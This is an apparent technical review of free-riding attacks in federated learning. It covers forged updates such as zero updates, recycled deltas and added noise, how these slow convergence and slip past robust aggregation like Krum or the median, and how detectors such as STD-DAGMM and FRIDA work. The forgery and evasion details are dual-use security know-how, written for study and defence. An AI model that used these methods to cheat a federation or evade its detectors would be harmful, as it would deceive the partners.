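For the spread between the runs, let v be the variance that batch noise adds to the honest clients' average in one round, and let h stand for κ + (1 − κ)c. Rewritten in these symbols, the theorem gives

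Var[θ̃(t) − θ(t)] → (1 + (1 − κ)²) · v / (1 − h²)

A single disguised free-rider whose noise has a constant standard deviation φ adds a further κ²φ² / (1 − h²) to the final model's variance. Fraboni and colleagues conclude that free-riders raise this variance without changing the model's expected value, and that the variance grows with the number of examples the free-riders declare.

The conclusion about averages is sound, but the variance formula for plain free-riding does not seem to follow from the model. The honest run and the run with free-riders have independent noise, so the variance of their difference must be the sum of their variances, which are v / (1 − c²) and (1 − κ)²v / (1 − h²) respectively. At c = 0.5, the second term is 1.33v without free-riders, 0.57v at κ = 0.5 and 0.10v at κ = 0.9. By this calculation, plain free-riders make the final model steadier, much as a smaller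 learning rate would. The published proof discards one term as vanishing by applying the formula for an infinite sum to a series that diverges. The paper's experiments also fit the corrected formula better, since the loss curves have smaller peaks when free-riders are present. The paper attributes these smaller peaks to a "regularization" effect.

The effect of added noise, by contrast, depends on how many free-riders add it and whether it fades. At c = 0.5, a single disguised free-rider with κ = 0.9 and constant noise would keep the parameter fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 2.9φ. Forty-five free-riders with the same total share and independent noise would cause fluctuations of only about 0.43φ, because most of their noise cancels. If the noise fades to zero over the rounds, as a careful forger's does, and the honest clients' batch noise fades too, the variance between runs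 also goes to zero.

The same results hold for FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the global model. The penalty makes c larger, so training takes more rounds even without free-riders.

These results depend on assumptions that real networks only partly satisfy. The loss must be close to a parabola, the batch noise must be Gaussian and roughly constant within a round, and each parameter must evolve independently of the others. The derivation also assumes that every client takes part in every round. A neural network's loss has many low points, and a run that moves at a different speed may settle in a different one. The theorems therefore describe the last stretch of training, near a particular solution, better than the beginning.

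These results also don't measure the effect of losing the data that free-riders withhold, because they compare against the honest clients training alone. If a hospital with unusual patients joins but doesn't train, the federation gets the model it would have had without that hospital, which may be worse than the one the partners expected.

### Recycled updates can keep the pace

A free-rider using delta weights resubmits the last global change, which pushes the model forwards instead of holding it back. Fraboni and colleagues did not analyse this attack. The calculation below extends their model to it in a few lines and is not a published result.

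The honest clients would change the error by −(1 − c)e(t), and they have a weight of 1 − κ. The free-riders submit e(t) − e(t−1), with a weight of κ. Adding both to e(t) gives

e(t+1) = [1 + κ − (1 − κ)(1 − c)] · e(t) − κ · e(t−1)

This is the equation for training with momentum, a standard technique that adds a fraction of the last step, here κ, to the next one. The free-riders multiply the honest part of each step by 1 − κ, which shortens it, and the momentum makes up for the loss. If the honest average U hardly changes from one round to the next, the global change D settles where D = (1 − κ)U + κD, which means D = U. The model then moves as fast as it would without free-riders.

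Substituting zᵗ for e(t) gives the quadratic equation z² − [1 + κ − (1 − κ)(1 − c)]z + κ = 0, and the size of its larger root is the long-run error factor per round. For κ = 0.5 and c = 0.99, this factor is 0.990, the same as for honest clients alone to three decimal places. For κ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the roots are complex, so the error swings across zero as it shrinks, with a factor of 0.71 per round. The factor would be 0.5 with honest clients alone and 0.75 with plain free-riding.

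The following table converts these factors into the rounds needed for a thousandfold reduction at the long-run pace:

| κ | c | Honest clients only | Plain free-riding | Delta weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 24 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 66 | 135 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 687 | 1,378 | 680 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 10 | 52 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 66 | 273 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 687 | 2,760 | 666 |

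The two roots multiply to κ, so the larger one is never below √κ. This is why delta weights slow training when honest training is fast. At κ = 0.75, the error can't shrink by more than about 13% a round. When honest training is slow, delta weights don't slow it further and can even speed it up, as momentum often does. Batch noise would reduce that gain, since the free-riders repeat last round's noise along with its progress.

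The scaled delta, which shortens the last change to allow for honest updates shrinking, should in theory do at least as well. Zhu and colleagues prove that it leaves the rate of convergence unchanged, assuming that the forged update correctly forecasts the next global change. If it does, then D = (1 − κ)U + κD again, so D = U for any c. In the one-parameter model, however, small forecasting errors die out only if c exceeds κ. With κ = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the pace settles at 0.9 a round after some early swings, but with c = 0.5 the forecasts keep overshooting and undershooting.

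A free-rider that could copy another client's current update would cause even less delay. Such copying is possible in designs without a central server, where clients see one another's submissions. *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL) with Lazy Clients* (2020) studies "lazy clients" that plagiarise an upload and add noise to hide it. On IID data a copied update points in the right direction, so the averaged update stays nearly as large, although it represents fewer clients' data. The paper derives an upper bound on the loss and finds that the number of rounds that minimises it depends on how many clients are lazy and how much noise they add. *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL)* (2021) gives a similar bound in terms of the proportion of lazy clients. Neither bound applies to an ordinary server-based federation, where a client sees only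 the global model.

### A larger server step

A server that knew κ could cancel the delay from plain free-riding. The free-riders' updates are zero, so the average update is (1 − κ) times what the honest clients would have produced. Multiplying it by 1/(1 − κ) before adding it to the global model restores the honest pace exactly:

e(t+1) = e(t) − [1/(1 − κ)] · (1 − κ)(1 − c) · e(t) = c · e(t)

With κ = 0.5, the server doubles each step. If it has access to individual updates, it can get the same result more simply by leaving out the zeros. The larger step is more useful under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, but the server then cannot measure κ directly.

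Overestimating κ can do more damage than the free-riders. Suppose all the clients are honest, but the server assumes κ = 0.9 and makes every step ten times as long. With c = 0.5, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4, and training diverges. A longer step also amplifies the noise from disguised free-riders.

The correction is dangerous against delta weights too, because the server would enlarge an update that already carries momentum. The momentum coefficient becomes κ/(1 − κ). At κ = 0.5 it equals 1, and the error then oscillates without dying out. Instead of guessing, a server with a validation set could try several step sizes and keep the one that gives the lowest loss. This would recover speed without identifying the free-riders, and would also help if training were slow for a reason other than free-riding.

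### What the experiments found

Fraboni and colleagues tested their theory with five honest clients and added one, five or 45 free-riders. Each free-rider claimed to hold as many examples as the average honest client. The paper labels these settings 15%, 50% and 90% free-riders, although one in six is closer to 17%. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits (with both IID and non-IID data), classifying small colour photographs, and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. They used both FedAvg and FedProx, with five or 20 passes through the local data per round. They also repeated the honest training 30 times from different starting points to measure how much honest runs vary.

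When free-riders held up to half of the weight, the loss fell "slightly slower" than in honest training but still converged within the planned number of rounds. At 90%, it could not converge in any reasonable number of rounds. The final accuracy was still similar in every setting and stayed within the range of the honest runs. Raising the noise to three times the estimated level made little difference.

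With 50% free-riders, the one-parameter model predicts at least twice as many rounds, which is more than "slightly slower" suggests. The two can both be right if the experiment ran for many more rounds than honest training needed. If honest training has nearly finished a third of the way along a plot, training at half the speed has nearly finished by two thirds, and the curves lie close together after that. The result at 90% agrees better with the model, which predicts at least ten times as many rounds.

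Zhu and colleagues used a larger federation and more kinds of forgery. They added 1, 50 or 150 free-riders to 50 honest clients, so κ was about 2%, 50% or 75%. All clients took part in every round and went through their data five times. The tasks used handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, again with IID and non-IID data. The digit experiments stopped after 300 rounds because computing resources were limited.

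A single free-rider made no visible difference, consistent with the predicted delay of about 2%. With 50 or 150 free-riders, final accuracy was similar under all the attacks, but plain free-riding, disguised free-riding and delta weights slowed convergence significantly. Training converged at close to the normal speed under the scaled delta and advanced attacks.

The plots do not include a count of the rounds needed to reach a given accuracy, so they cannot confirm a factor of two or four. For IID clothing pictures, they run to 100 rounds with one free-rider, 300 with 50 and 400 with 150. For non-IID data, they run to 200, 600 and 800 rounds. The researchers presumably chose these lengths to let the slowest attacks catch up, and the lengths are at least compatible with the predicted order of delay. The vertical axes in the panels with many free-riders start at 60% to 80% accuracy, which makes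 the remaining gaps look larger than they would on a full scale.

The results for plain free-riding, disguised free-riding and the scaled delta fit the algebra, but the results for delta weights are puzzling. Training took many rounds and used a small learning rate, so c was probably close to 1 for most parameters. In that case, training with delta weights should have kept the honest pace even at κ = 0.75. Delta weights also slowed training much more than the scaled delta did, which is odd because the scaled delta is normally a shorter version of the same vector.

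One possible explanation is that a network improves along many directions at different speeds. Much of the early gain in accuracy may come from directions in which honest training is fast, where the limit of √κ applies. But at κ = 0.75 this limit still allows error to fall tenfold every 16 rounds, so it could explain a slow start but hardly a lag over hundreds of rounds. A replication that counted rounds to a fixed loss would settle the question. Until then, an operator should treat the slowdown from delta weights as uncertain, somewhere between almost none and the full slowdown from plain free-riding.

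A third experiment appears in *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024), which proposes detecting free-riders by using privacy attacks to look for traces of real training. In the experiment, a federation of 10 clients with 0, 1, 3 or 5 free-riders trains AlexNet, an image classifier with 62 million parameters, on non-IID colour photographs. *FRIDA* plots the results to show that free-riders slow convergence and so make honest participants use more time and computation.

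If the free-riders are among the ten clients, the one-parameter model predicts at least 1.1, 1.4 and 2 times as many rounds. If they are added to the ten, the figures are 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5. Adding free-riders to a fixed group of honest clients, as Fraboni and colleagues did, isolates the delay. Replacing honest clients with free-riders also removes training data, so a lower curve in the plot may reflect both the delay and the missing data. Lee and colleagues replaced honest clients in their sleep-staging experiments, so part of the lost accuracy may simply come from having fewer real recordings.

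### When delay becomes a worse model

In the experiments where 90% of clients were free-riders, the loss had not finished falling when training ended, but accuracy was normal. Fraboni and colleagues explain that honest training reaches its final accuracy early, and that further training lowers the loss without improving the predictions.

This happens because accuracy measures only whether the right answer gets the highest score. Suppose a model chooses between two classes and gives the right one a probability of 0.55. The answer is correct, and the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.60. If further training raises the probability to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05, but accuracy stays the same because the answer was already correct.

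In the one-parameter model, an accuracy test can miss a large delay if it is run too late. Let c be 0.5, and suppose accuracy stops improving once the error falls to 10% of its starting value. Honest clients reach that point in about 3 rounds, and a federation with κ = 0.9 takes about 45. A test after 50 rounds would show equal accuracy, although the slower run would still have 7.7% of its original error and need another 85 rounds to reach 0.1%. After 20 rounds, the slower run would still have 36% of its original error and probably visibly worse accuracy.

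Equal accuracy at the end of a long run is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing. On tasks that need finer distinctions, accuracy may keep rising for as long as the loss falls. Some users also rely on the model's probabilities. A hospital that orders further tests for every patient above a 10% risk needs accurate risk estimates, and a model with unfinished training may give the correct diagnosis with the wrong confidence.

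Most federations stop training at an agreed number of rounds, date or budget, rather than when the model stops changing. Under a fixed limit, a few free-riders leave the model slightly less trained, but a large share can leave it barely trained. With c = 0.9 and a limit of 50 rounds, the honest clients alone would finish with 0.5% of the initial error. With free-riders, the figure is 1.2% at κ = 0.15, 7.7% at κ = 0.5 and 61% at κ = 0.9.

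Even when the budget is ample, two common settings can turn the delay caused by free-riders into a permanently worse model. A server that stops once a round brings less than some minimum improvement will stop too early, because free-riders reduce the improvement per round. A schedule that lowers the learning rate after a fixed number of rounds will slow the honest clients before they have trained the model enough. An operator who suspects free-riding can guard against both problems by basing the stopping rule and the schedule on the loss on held-out data instead of the round number or a single round's improvement.

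### The survey's claims about utility and speed

Liang and colleagues claim that free-riding has no serious effect on the model's utility. This holds if training runs long enough and the model is compared with what the honest clients could have achieved alone. Theory and the simulations by Fraboni, Zhu and their colleagues both support this for free-riders that return the global model, add fading noise to it or recycle past changes. The claim doesn't hold when free-riders add large constant noise, when training is short or when the federation was counting on the free-riders' data.

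*Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) takes the opposite view, that training usually converges but free-riders still degrade the model, though it gives no measurement. In Nakamura's results, accuracy with 10% free-riders is within 1.09 percentage points of accuracy in an honest run. But a detector excluded the clients it caught, and there was no run with free-riders and no detector. The figures therefore show that the defended system works well, but not how much harm the free-riders would have done without the detector.

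The delay from free-riding depends on the free-riders' share of the weight and on how they forge their updates, so it is not always serious. One plain free-rider among ten equal clients adds little more than a tenth to a slow training run, which a project manager might never notice. When plain free-riders hold half of the weight, the number of rounds at least doubles, and so does the honest clients' computation, since they train in every round. Free-riders that use the scaled delta or the advanced attack may cause almost no delay at any share that Zhu and colleagues tested.

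Other figures for the delay are hard to use. The survey *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* describes an attack in which a client trains on a small dataset but claims to have a large one, and reports that this "reduced the model convergence time by 50%". Literally, that means training became faster, though slower was probably intended. The figure also comes from somebody else's experiment, and the survey doesn't give the free-rider's share.

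The evidence also weakens Nakamura's argument that free-riders must be a minority because a majority would keep the model from improving. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, training still reached a comparable accuracy when free-riders held 75% of the weight. A free-rider does no training in the extra rounds, so it might be willing to wait. The attackers' self-interest therefore gives a detector that relies on an honest majority less protection than Nakamura's argument suggests.

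## Why ordinary poisoning defences miss free-riders

Most defences against poisoning look for updates that differ from the rest, because an attacker who wants to damage a model usually has to send something unusual. Fraboni and colleagues argue that this approach does not suit free-riding, since a free-rider's submission is by design equivalent to the global model. Recasens and colleagues also doubt that defences built for overt attacks can detect such a passive one.

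Robust aggregation, a family of combining rules that limit the influence of abnormal updates, aims to protect the model. *PASS* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) points out that these rules tolerate attackers instead of detecting and removing them. The server can stop a saboteur by ignoring its update, but a free-rider treated the same way still receives the model in the next round.

The worked examples below are illustrations, not published results. Most use nine honest clients and one free-rider, all weighted equally.

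### Length and individual values

Norm clipping sets a maximum length for updates and scales down anything longer. It works well against a client that sends huge values, but a plain free-rider's update has zero length. A delta-weights forgery, which resubmits the last global change, is usually shorter than an honest update. The advanced attack of Zhu and colleagues matches the honest length, so clipping shortens it no more than it shortens honest updates. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe a version that sets the limit at the median length of past updates, which can shorten many honest updates while leaving a free-rider's unchanged.

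The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean combine client updates one parameter at a time. The median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean discards the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. Both are designed for harmful values that lie at the extremes, but a free-rider's zero update usually lies near the middle, because often some honest clients raise a parameter while others lower it.

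Suppose the server discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. If some of the nine honest values are positive and others negative, the trimmed mean drops two of them and keeps the free-rider's zero, whose weight rises from 1/10 to 1/8. The server discards the zero only if all nine honest clients push the parameter in the same direction.

The median can do more harm because it can stop a parameter from moving at all. Suppose that, of ten honest clients, six send updates that would raise a parameter and four send updates that would lower it, while three plain free-riders send zeros. The median is the seventh of the thirteen values in order, which is a zero, so the parameter does not move. FedAvg would have moved it by 10/13 of the honest clients' average update. Late in training, when honest clients disagree about many parameters, three free-riders could keep much of the model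 from changing.

### When Krum picks the free-rider

Krum uses a single client's update as the global update instead of averaging them all. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then takes the one with the lowest score. If the server allows for f attackers among n clients, each score counts the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which is seven for ten clients and one attacker.

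Let every honest update have length 1 and let all of them be at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two honest updates is then 1² + 1² = 2, and the squared distance from an honest update to the free-rider's zero is 1. The scores are:

- honest client: 1 + 6 × 2 = 13
- free-rider: 7 × 1 = 7

Krum picks the zero update, so the global model doesn't change. In the next round, the honest clients start from the same model and produce nearly the same updates, so Krum picks the zero update again. Training has stopped unless the random choice of training batches changes Krum's ranking. FedAvg would have lost a tenth of its progress in each round.

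If honest updates have a cosine of ρ with one another, the squared distance between two of them is 2(1 − ρ), and the scores change as follows:

| Cosine between honest updates | Honest client's score | Free-rider's score | Krum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 7 | The free-rider |
| 0.25 | 10 | 7 | The free-rider |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 7 | An honest client |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 7 | An honest client |

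The switch comes at a cosine of 0.5, and honest updates can fall below that during normal training. In the earlier example based on the geometry of Zhu and colleagues, the cosine fell to 0.5 after 46 rounds, when a tenth of the original distance to the final model remained. Krum would stall around there, though this is a rough estimate because the geometry assumes that the server has been averaging updates. With strongly non-IID data, the cosine may be below 0.5 from the first round, and the model might never leave its starting point. An operator who stops training when the model stops changing could mistake the stall for convergence.

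Krum can still pick a free-rider that submits random noise. If the noise is at right angles to the honest updates and s times as long as one of them, Krum picks it whenever ρ is below (1 − s²)/2. For noise half as long as an honest update, the limit is 0.375.

A free-rider using delta weights submits the last global change, which under Krum is the single update picked in the previous round. This forgery is nearly a copy of one honest client's current update, as long as that client's data shape its updates more than batch noise does. That client and the free-rider then each have one neighbour at almost no distance, which lowers their scores to about 12(1 − ρ), against 14(1 − ρ) for everybody else. Krum will therefore tend to pick one of the two again, and the model will drift towards whatever suits that client's data.

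Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest scores, so a single zero update cannot stop training. It may still keep the zero update and discard honest ones. Bulyan, which Liang and colleagues describe as a combination of a Krum variant and the trimmed mean, could favour the zero update at both stages.

### Direction

FoolsGold defends against one attacker who controls several fake clients. These clients share an objective and push the model in the same direction, so FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates point the same way. Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, note that this assumes honest clients' updates are more random than attackers'. Free-riders who send independent noise violate that assumption because their updates are more random than honest ones. Early in training on IID data, honest updates are almost parallel, so FoolsGold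 could penalise the honest clients and spare the free-riders.

A defence that looks for similar updates would catch two free-riders who submit identical delta weights, but not if each adds different noise. Lin and colleagues expect a filter based on angles to fail against a delta-weights forgery, which points in much the same direction as honest updates. They expect the same of defences that cluster the updates and treat the largest cluster as normal.

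Recasens and colleagues tested a simple check of this type, which compares each update's direction with that of a randomly chosen client's update and flags outliers. They used 100 clients with IID data, ten of them free-riders. They scored the check by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged clients that are free-riders) and recall (the share of free-riders that are flagged). Flagging every client would give an F1 of 0.18. The check scored 0.22 against disguised free-riding, 0.09 against delta weights with noise and 0.08 against the advanced attack.

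FLTrust handles free-riders better because the server computes its own reference update by training on a small clean dataset. The server calculates the cosine between this update and each client's, sets negative cosines to zero, rescales all the updates to the length of its own, and averages them with the cosines as weights. An update of pure noise gets a weight near zero. The cosine of a plain free-rider's zero update is undefined, but a sensible implementation would give it no weight either. FLTrust should therefore prevent most of the delay from these two methods, and the weights over several rounds would help an operator identify clients that may be free-riding.

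FLTrust does much worse against delta weights. Suppose that honest updates have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another and with the server's update, so each honest client gets a weight of 0.2. Averaging nine such updates cancels much of the difference between them and leaves a vector of length 0.54, whose cosine with the server's update is 0.2/0.54 = 0.37. A free-rider that resubmits this average gets almost twice an honest client's weight, and FLTrust also scales the forgery up to full length. If the free-rider instead adds enough noise to reach full length, as in the advanced attack, its cosine falls to 0.2, the same as an honest client's.

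### Accuracy on a validation set

A server with labelled examples can also test the accuracy of each submission, but free-riders are not easy to detect this way. A plain free-rider returns a model exactly as accurate as the current global model, and delta weights repeat a step that has just improved that model. This makes free-riding an exception among the attacks that Liang and colleagues class as untargeted, most of which they say are easy to detect by observing the model's accuracy. In *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) make the same objection to defences that score clients on validation data, because good camouflage has little effect on accuracy and so the free-rider's score doesn't fall quickly.

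The server could be stricter and require every update to improve the model. An update of all zeros would fail that test, but so would many honest updates late in training. A validation set of 500 examples measures accuracy in steps of 0.2 percentage points, and a single honest client may improve accuracy by less than that in a round.

Ranking clients by accuracy can even put a free-rider above an honest client. An honest client that holds examples of only one or two of the ten digits may train a model that gets worse at the others. The free-rider's unchanged copy of the global model then scores higher.

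### What experiments have found

Few experiments have directly tested poisoning defences against free-riders. Xu and Lyu trained a digit recogniser with ten honest clients and two free-riders that uploaded random numbers between −1 and 1. Only ordinary FedAvg and their own reputation scheme, RFFL, were consistently robust. Multi-Krum lost accuracy, while FoolsGold, median aggregation and SignSGD, in which clients send only the sign of each value, were not robust.

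Xu and Lyu attribute FedAvg's success to the noise having a mean of zero. For the median, they suggest that honest gradients may be so small that noise takes their place.

There is some reason to doubt the result for the median. With ten honest values and two extreme ones, the median always lies between the fourth and seventh honest values, so two free-riders should not be able to ruin it. The same paper also tested two clients that relabelled images of 1 as 7. FedAvg reached 96.8% accuracy, but SignSGD reached 9.1% and the median 0.3%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Two such clients are very unlikely to have caused these failures when FedAvg, which has no defence, still worked. A fault in the software or its settings seems more likely, and it may have affected the free-rider tests too. The paper's main comparison of accuracy without attackers omits SignSGD and the median, so it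 cannot show whether there was a fault.

The experiment also tested only crude noise, so it does not show whether a zero update can stall training under Krum or the median. Existing software would make this easy to test.

Wang and colleagues compared their own detector, PASS, with the median, the trimmed mean and SignSGD. These three rules don't exclude clients, so they added the removal threshold from RFFL. With suitable settings, every method could then remove nearly all the free-riders, but PASS also removed about 20% of honest clients, and the others removed more. The comparison depends heavily on the borrowed threshold, so it is weak evidence of how the rules perform in normal use.

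### Honest clients that look like free-riders

Tightening a defence to catch free-riders risks flagging honest clients, especially on non-IID data. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that differences between clients' data can make normal updates look like anomalies. When Recasens and colleagues ran their direction check on eight clients, one of which used the advanced attack, it scored 0.46 on IID data and about 0.20 on non-IID data, below the 0.22 it would have scored by flagging all eight.

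The survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues is inconsistent about robust aggregation. It lists the median and the trimmed mean among the methods that often lose effectiveness on non-IID data, but elsewhere describes both as helpful because they remove extreme values from clients whose data differ most. In a federation of hospitals, those clients may hold the data the others wanted. A rule that discards the update from a hospital with unusual patients and keeps a free-rider's zeros harms the federation both by losing useful information and by keeping an update that contributes nothing.

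Small datasets cause a similar problem. A clinic that goes once through 40 scans in batches of 20 takes two training steps, while a hospital doing the same with 4,000 scans takes 200. If each step is small, the clinic's update may be about a hundredth as long as the hospital's, which puts it much closer to a free-rider's zero update than to the other honest updates. Badly labelled data can have a comparable effect, because the changes from contradictory examples partly cancel.

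A contribution score cannot fully separate a client that gives little from one that gives nothing. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020), which proposes the CFFL reputation scheme, describes choosing the threshold as a key challenge. A low threshold keeps clients with small contributions, while a strict one can reduce accuracy. RFFL permanently removes any client whose reputation falls below a third of an equal share. Whether the clinic deserves removal depends on the federation's agreement and cannot be determined from statistics of its updates.

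### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Every defence described so far requires access to each client's update. Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates, so it cannot compute a median, a distance between clients or an accuracy score for an individual client. Lin and colleagues suggest that detecting free-riders in such a system might require advances in cryptography.

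Recasens and colleagues review ways around the obstacle. Servers can compare encrypted updates, but this takes too much computation for most real applications. They can also test groups of clients instead of individuals, which takes less computation but is generally less accurate. A third design uses two servers, one that handles the clients' identities and one that sees their updates without names, and adds one transfer between the servers per round.

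The two-server design solves only part of the problem. To exclude a free-rider, the servers have to link the suspicious update back to its sender, and a detector that follows clients over many rounds needs a stable label for each. The second server also sees every update in full, and an update can reveal details of the client's training data even if the server does not know who the client is.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about a single record or client from the results of training. In federated learning it usually involves clipping the updates and adding random noise, either at the server or, in the local version, at each client. Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε mean stronger protection.

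Local noise added for differential privacy makes honest updates look partly random, so free-riders are harder to detect. Recasens and colleagues tested this with eight clients, one of them a free-rider using the advanced attack on IID data. Two of their detectors check whether clients have trained on examples that the server supplied. These scored 0.94 and 0.86 without differential privacy, but 0.21 and 0.20 with ε = 9, the weakest protection tested, which is no better than flagging everyone. Two other detectors estimate the mix of labels in a client's data. One fell from 0.90 to 0.72, and the other rose from 0.84 to 0.90. The training settings differed somewhat between the two experiments, but hardly enough to explain why the first two detectors' scores fell so far.

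Under local differential privacy at ε = 9, the label-based detectors scored only 0.60 and 0.30 against delta weights with noise. Recasens and colleagues' conclusion that these detectors remain robust under local differential privacy is therefore too general.

Differential privacy can also expose a free-rider. In the version Lin and colleagues studied, clients join rounds at random, which makes it harder to infer who took part. A delta-weights forgery then contains the shared model's changes from all the rounds since the free-rider last took part.

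Lin and colleagues simulated 20 such free-riders among 100 clients and looked for them in rounds 20, 40, 60 and 80. The forged updates were much more spread out than honest ones, and both detectors found all 20 free-riders. Their detection seems to depend on careless forgery, since the large spread suggests that they did not divide the difference by the number of rounds it covered. They also added no noise to their delta weights.

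Random participation, rather than the privacy noise, exposes free-riders. A federation of phones that each join only occasionally therefore gets the same benefit without differential privacy, provided that the server withholds the model from clients it has not selected. Ten hospitals that all train in every round would not benefit, because their participation is not random. Adding noise at the server also slows convergence, which is the main harm that free-riders do.

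### Whether specific defences existed

Defences specific to free-riding already existed when Liang and colleagues claimed in 2023 that there were none. Lin and colleagues, whom they cite for the attack, had proposed the detector STD-DAGMM in 2019. In 2020, *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* reported that CFFL always isolated a lone free-rider that uploaded random values, and Xu and Lyu tested RFFL against free-riders. Chen and colleagues proposed WEF-Defense in 2022, and PASS appeared the same year.

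The survey's own list of protections against untargeted poisoning includes one that directly tests for free-riding, whatever its main purpose. This defence, attestedFL, compares successive updates from the same client and removes models that appear not to have been trained.

Standard federated learning has no specific safeguard against free-riding, as *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* observed, and adding robust aggregation does not provide one. Liang and colleagues attribute the lack of defences to the attack's covert purpose and limited destructiveness, which plausibly explain why researchers have paid it less attention. Fraboni and colleagues called the threat under-investigated, and Recasens and colleagues still describe it as relatively understudied. When Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues counted papers by type of attack, poisoning dominated, particularly in 2023 and 2024,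 while free-riding appeared only in the later years.

The detectors that do exist each need something that a federation may not have:

| Year | Detector | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | STD-DAGMM (Lin and colleagues) | Individual updates, most of them honest |
| 2020 | CFFL (*Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*) | Validation data at the server |
| 2020 | RFFL (Xu and Lyu) | Individual updates, with honest ones that resemble the average |
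| 2022 | WEF-Defense (Chen and colleagues) | Clients that record how often their weights change and upload the record |
| 2022 | PASS (Wang and colleagues) | Clients that test one another's updates on their own data |
| 2024 | FRIDA, training check (Recasens and colleagues) | Labelled examples at the server, and clients that agree to train on them |
| 2024 | FRIDA, label check (Recasens and colleagues) | Individual updates and the size of each client's dataset |
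| 2026 | Simulated attack patterns (Nakamura) | Individual updates and an honest majority |

None of these detectors works under ordinary secure aggregation, because all of them need somebody to examine individual updates. WEF-Defense and PASS also depend on information from the clients, including those under suspicion. An operator choosing a detector should first check what the server can access and what the clients have agreed to do, since those conditions may rule out a detector however accurate it is.

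## Detecting free-riders by the statistics of their updates

The easiest evidence for a server to examine is the update itself. The server can measure an update's size and direction and compare it with other clients' updates, without any data of its own or help from the clients. Published methods range from a single subtraction to a neural network that the server trains on the updates, but the neural networks have not proved clearly better.

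### Cheap checks

The server can detect plain free-riders, which return the shared model unchanged, because their updates are exactly zero. A client whose software crashed might do the same, so a zero update is good evidence that the client did not train, but not that anyone meant to cheat.

If two or more free-riders use delta weights in the same round, the server can detect them because their updates are identical. To catch a single free-rider, the server can compare each update with the last change in the global model. If the cosine similarity between the two is 1 to several decimal places, the client has almost certainly copied the change, either at full size (delta weights) or rescaled (scaled delta).

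Free-riders can defeat exact comparisons by adding noise, so the remaining checks are statistical:

| Check | Forgeries it exposes | Forgeries it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length of zero | Plain free-riding | All others |
| Two identical updates | Delta weights or scaled delta from several clients | A lone free-rider, or any forgery with its own noise |
| Cosine of 1 with the last global change | Delta weights or scaled delta, even from one client | Forgeries with noise |
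| Unusual length or standard deviation | Noise of the wrong size; delta weights late in training or with a small server learning rate | Noise of the right size; the advanced attack |
| Unusual cosine with other clients' updates | Random weights and disguised free-riding, while honest updates still agree | The same forgeries once honest updates diverge; delta weights with noise |

Checking an update's length is nearly the same as checking its standard deviation. If the update's entries average close to zero, its standard deviation is about its length divided by the square root of the number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues plotted length, standard deviation and cosine over 100 rounds on IID digits. Disguised free-riding, delta weights and the scaled delta all stood out, but the advanced attack did not.

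The statistical checks need a threshold for "unusual". Recasens and colleagues use a z-score, which is the distance between a client's value and the mean of all clients, divided by the standard deviation across clients. Free-riders influence both the mean and the standard deviation, so they partly hide themselves. Suppose that all honest clients' updates have one length, and that a fraction p of the clients are free-riders whose updates all have another. However far apart the two lengths are, each free-rider's z-score is

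z = √((1 − p) / p)

In this example, the free-riders' score is 3 when 10% of clients free-ride, 2 at 20% and 1 at 50%. A rule that flags scores above 2 therefore catches nobody once free-riders make up 20% of the clients.

Recasens and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the mean and settled on 1. That threshold is strict enough to flag about 32% of clients in any round when nobody is free-riding and the values follow a bell curve. The researchers' F1 scores don't measure this problem, because F1 depends on the number of free-riders caught and an honest federation has none. A better rule would measure each client's distance from the median in units of the median absolute deviation (the median of all clients' distances from that median), since a minority of free-riders cannot move either figure very far.

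Update length was a fairly good indicator of free-riding in a small federation, even against the advanced attack, which is built to match the lengths of honest updates. With one free-rider among eight clients, the length check scored an F1 of 0.86 on IID photographs in ten classes and 0.56 when the data were strongly non-IID, compared with 0.22 for flagging every client. On photographs in a hundred classes, it scored 0.60 on IID data and 0.92 on strongly non-IID data, so neither kind of data was consistently harder for this check.

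The forger in these tests was probably weaker than the one Zhu and colleagues designed. It had no data, so it could not work out the constant C by training honestly for a few rounds. Recasens and colleagues instead set C to the distance the model had moved from its starting point divided by the length of the current model, a ratio that can hardly exceed 1. The attack formula then gives noise nearly as long as the scaled delta, or longer, even in the first rounds, when honest updates on IID data are still almost parallel.

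### How STD-DAGMM works

Lin and colleagues wanted a detector that would notice unusual patterns in an update as well as unusual sizes. They took DAGMM (Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model), a general method for finding anomalies in data with very many dimensions, and added one feature to it. Their version, STD-DAGMM, works as follows:

1. The server writes out each client's update as one long vector. For their digit-recognition network, the vector has nearly 200,000 entries.
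2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input, compresses the vector into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. A few numbers cannot hold everything, so the network learns what most updates have in common and should rebuild an unusual one badly.
3. The server measures the Euclidean distance and the cosine distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. It also takes the standard deviation of the original. It adds these three figures to the compressed numbers to form a short list, z.
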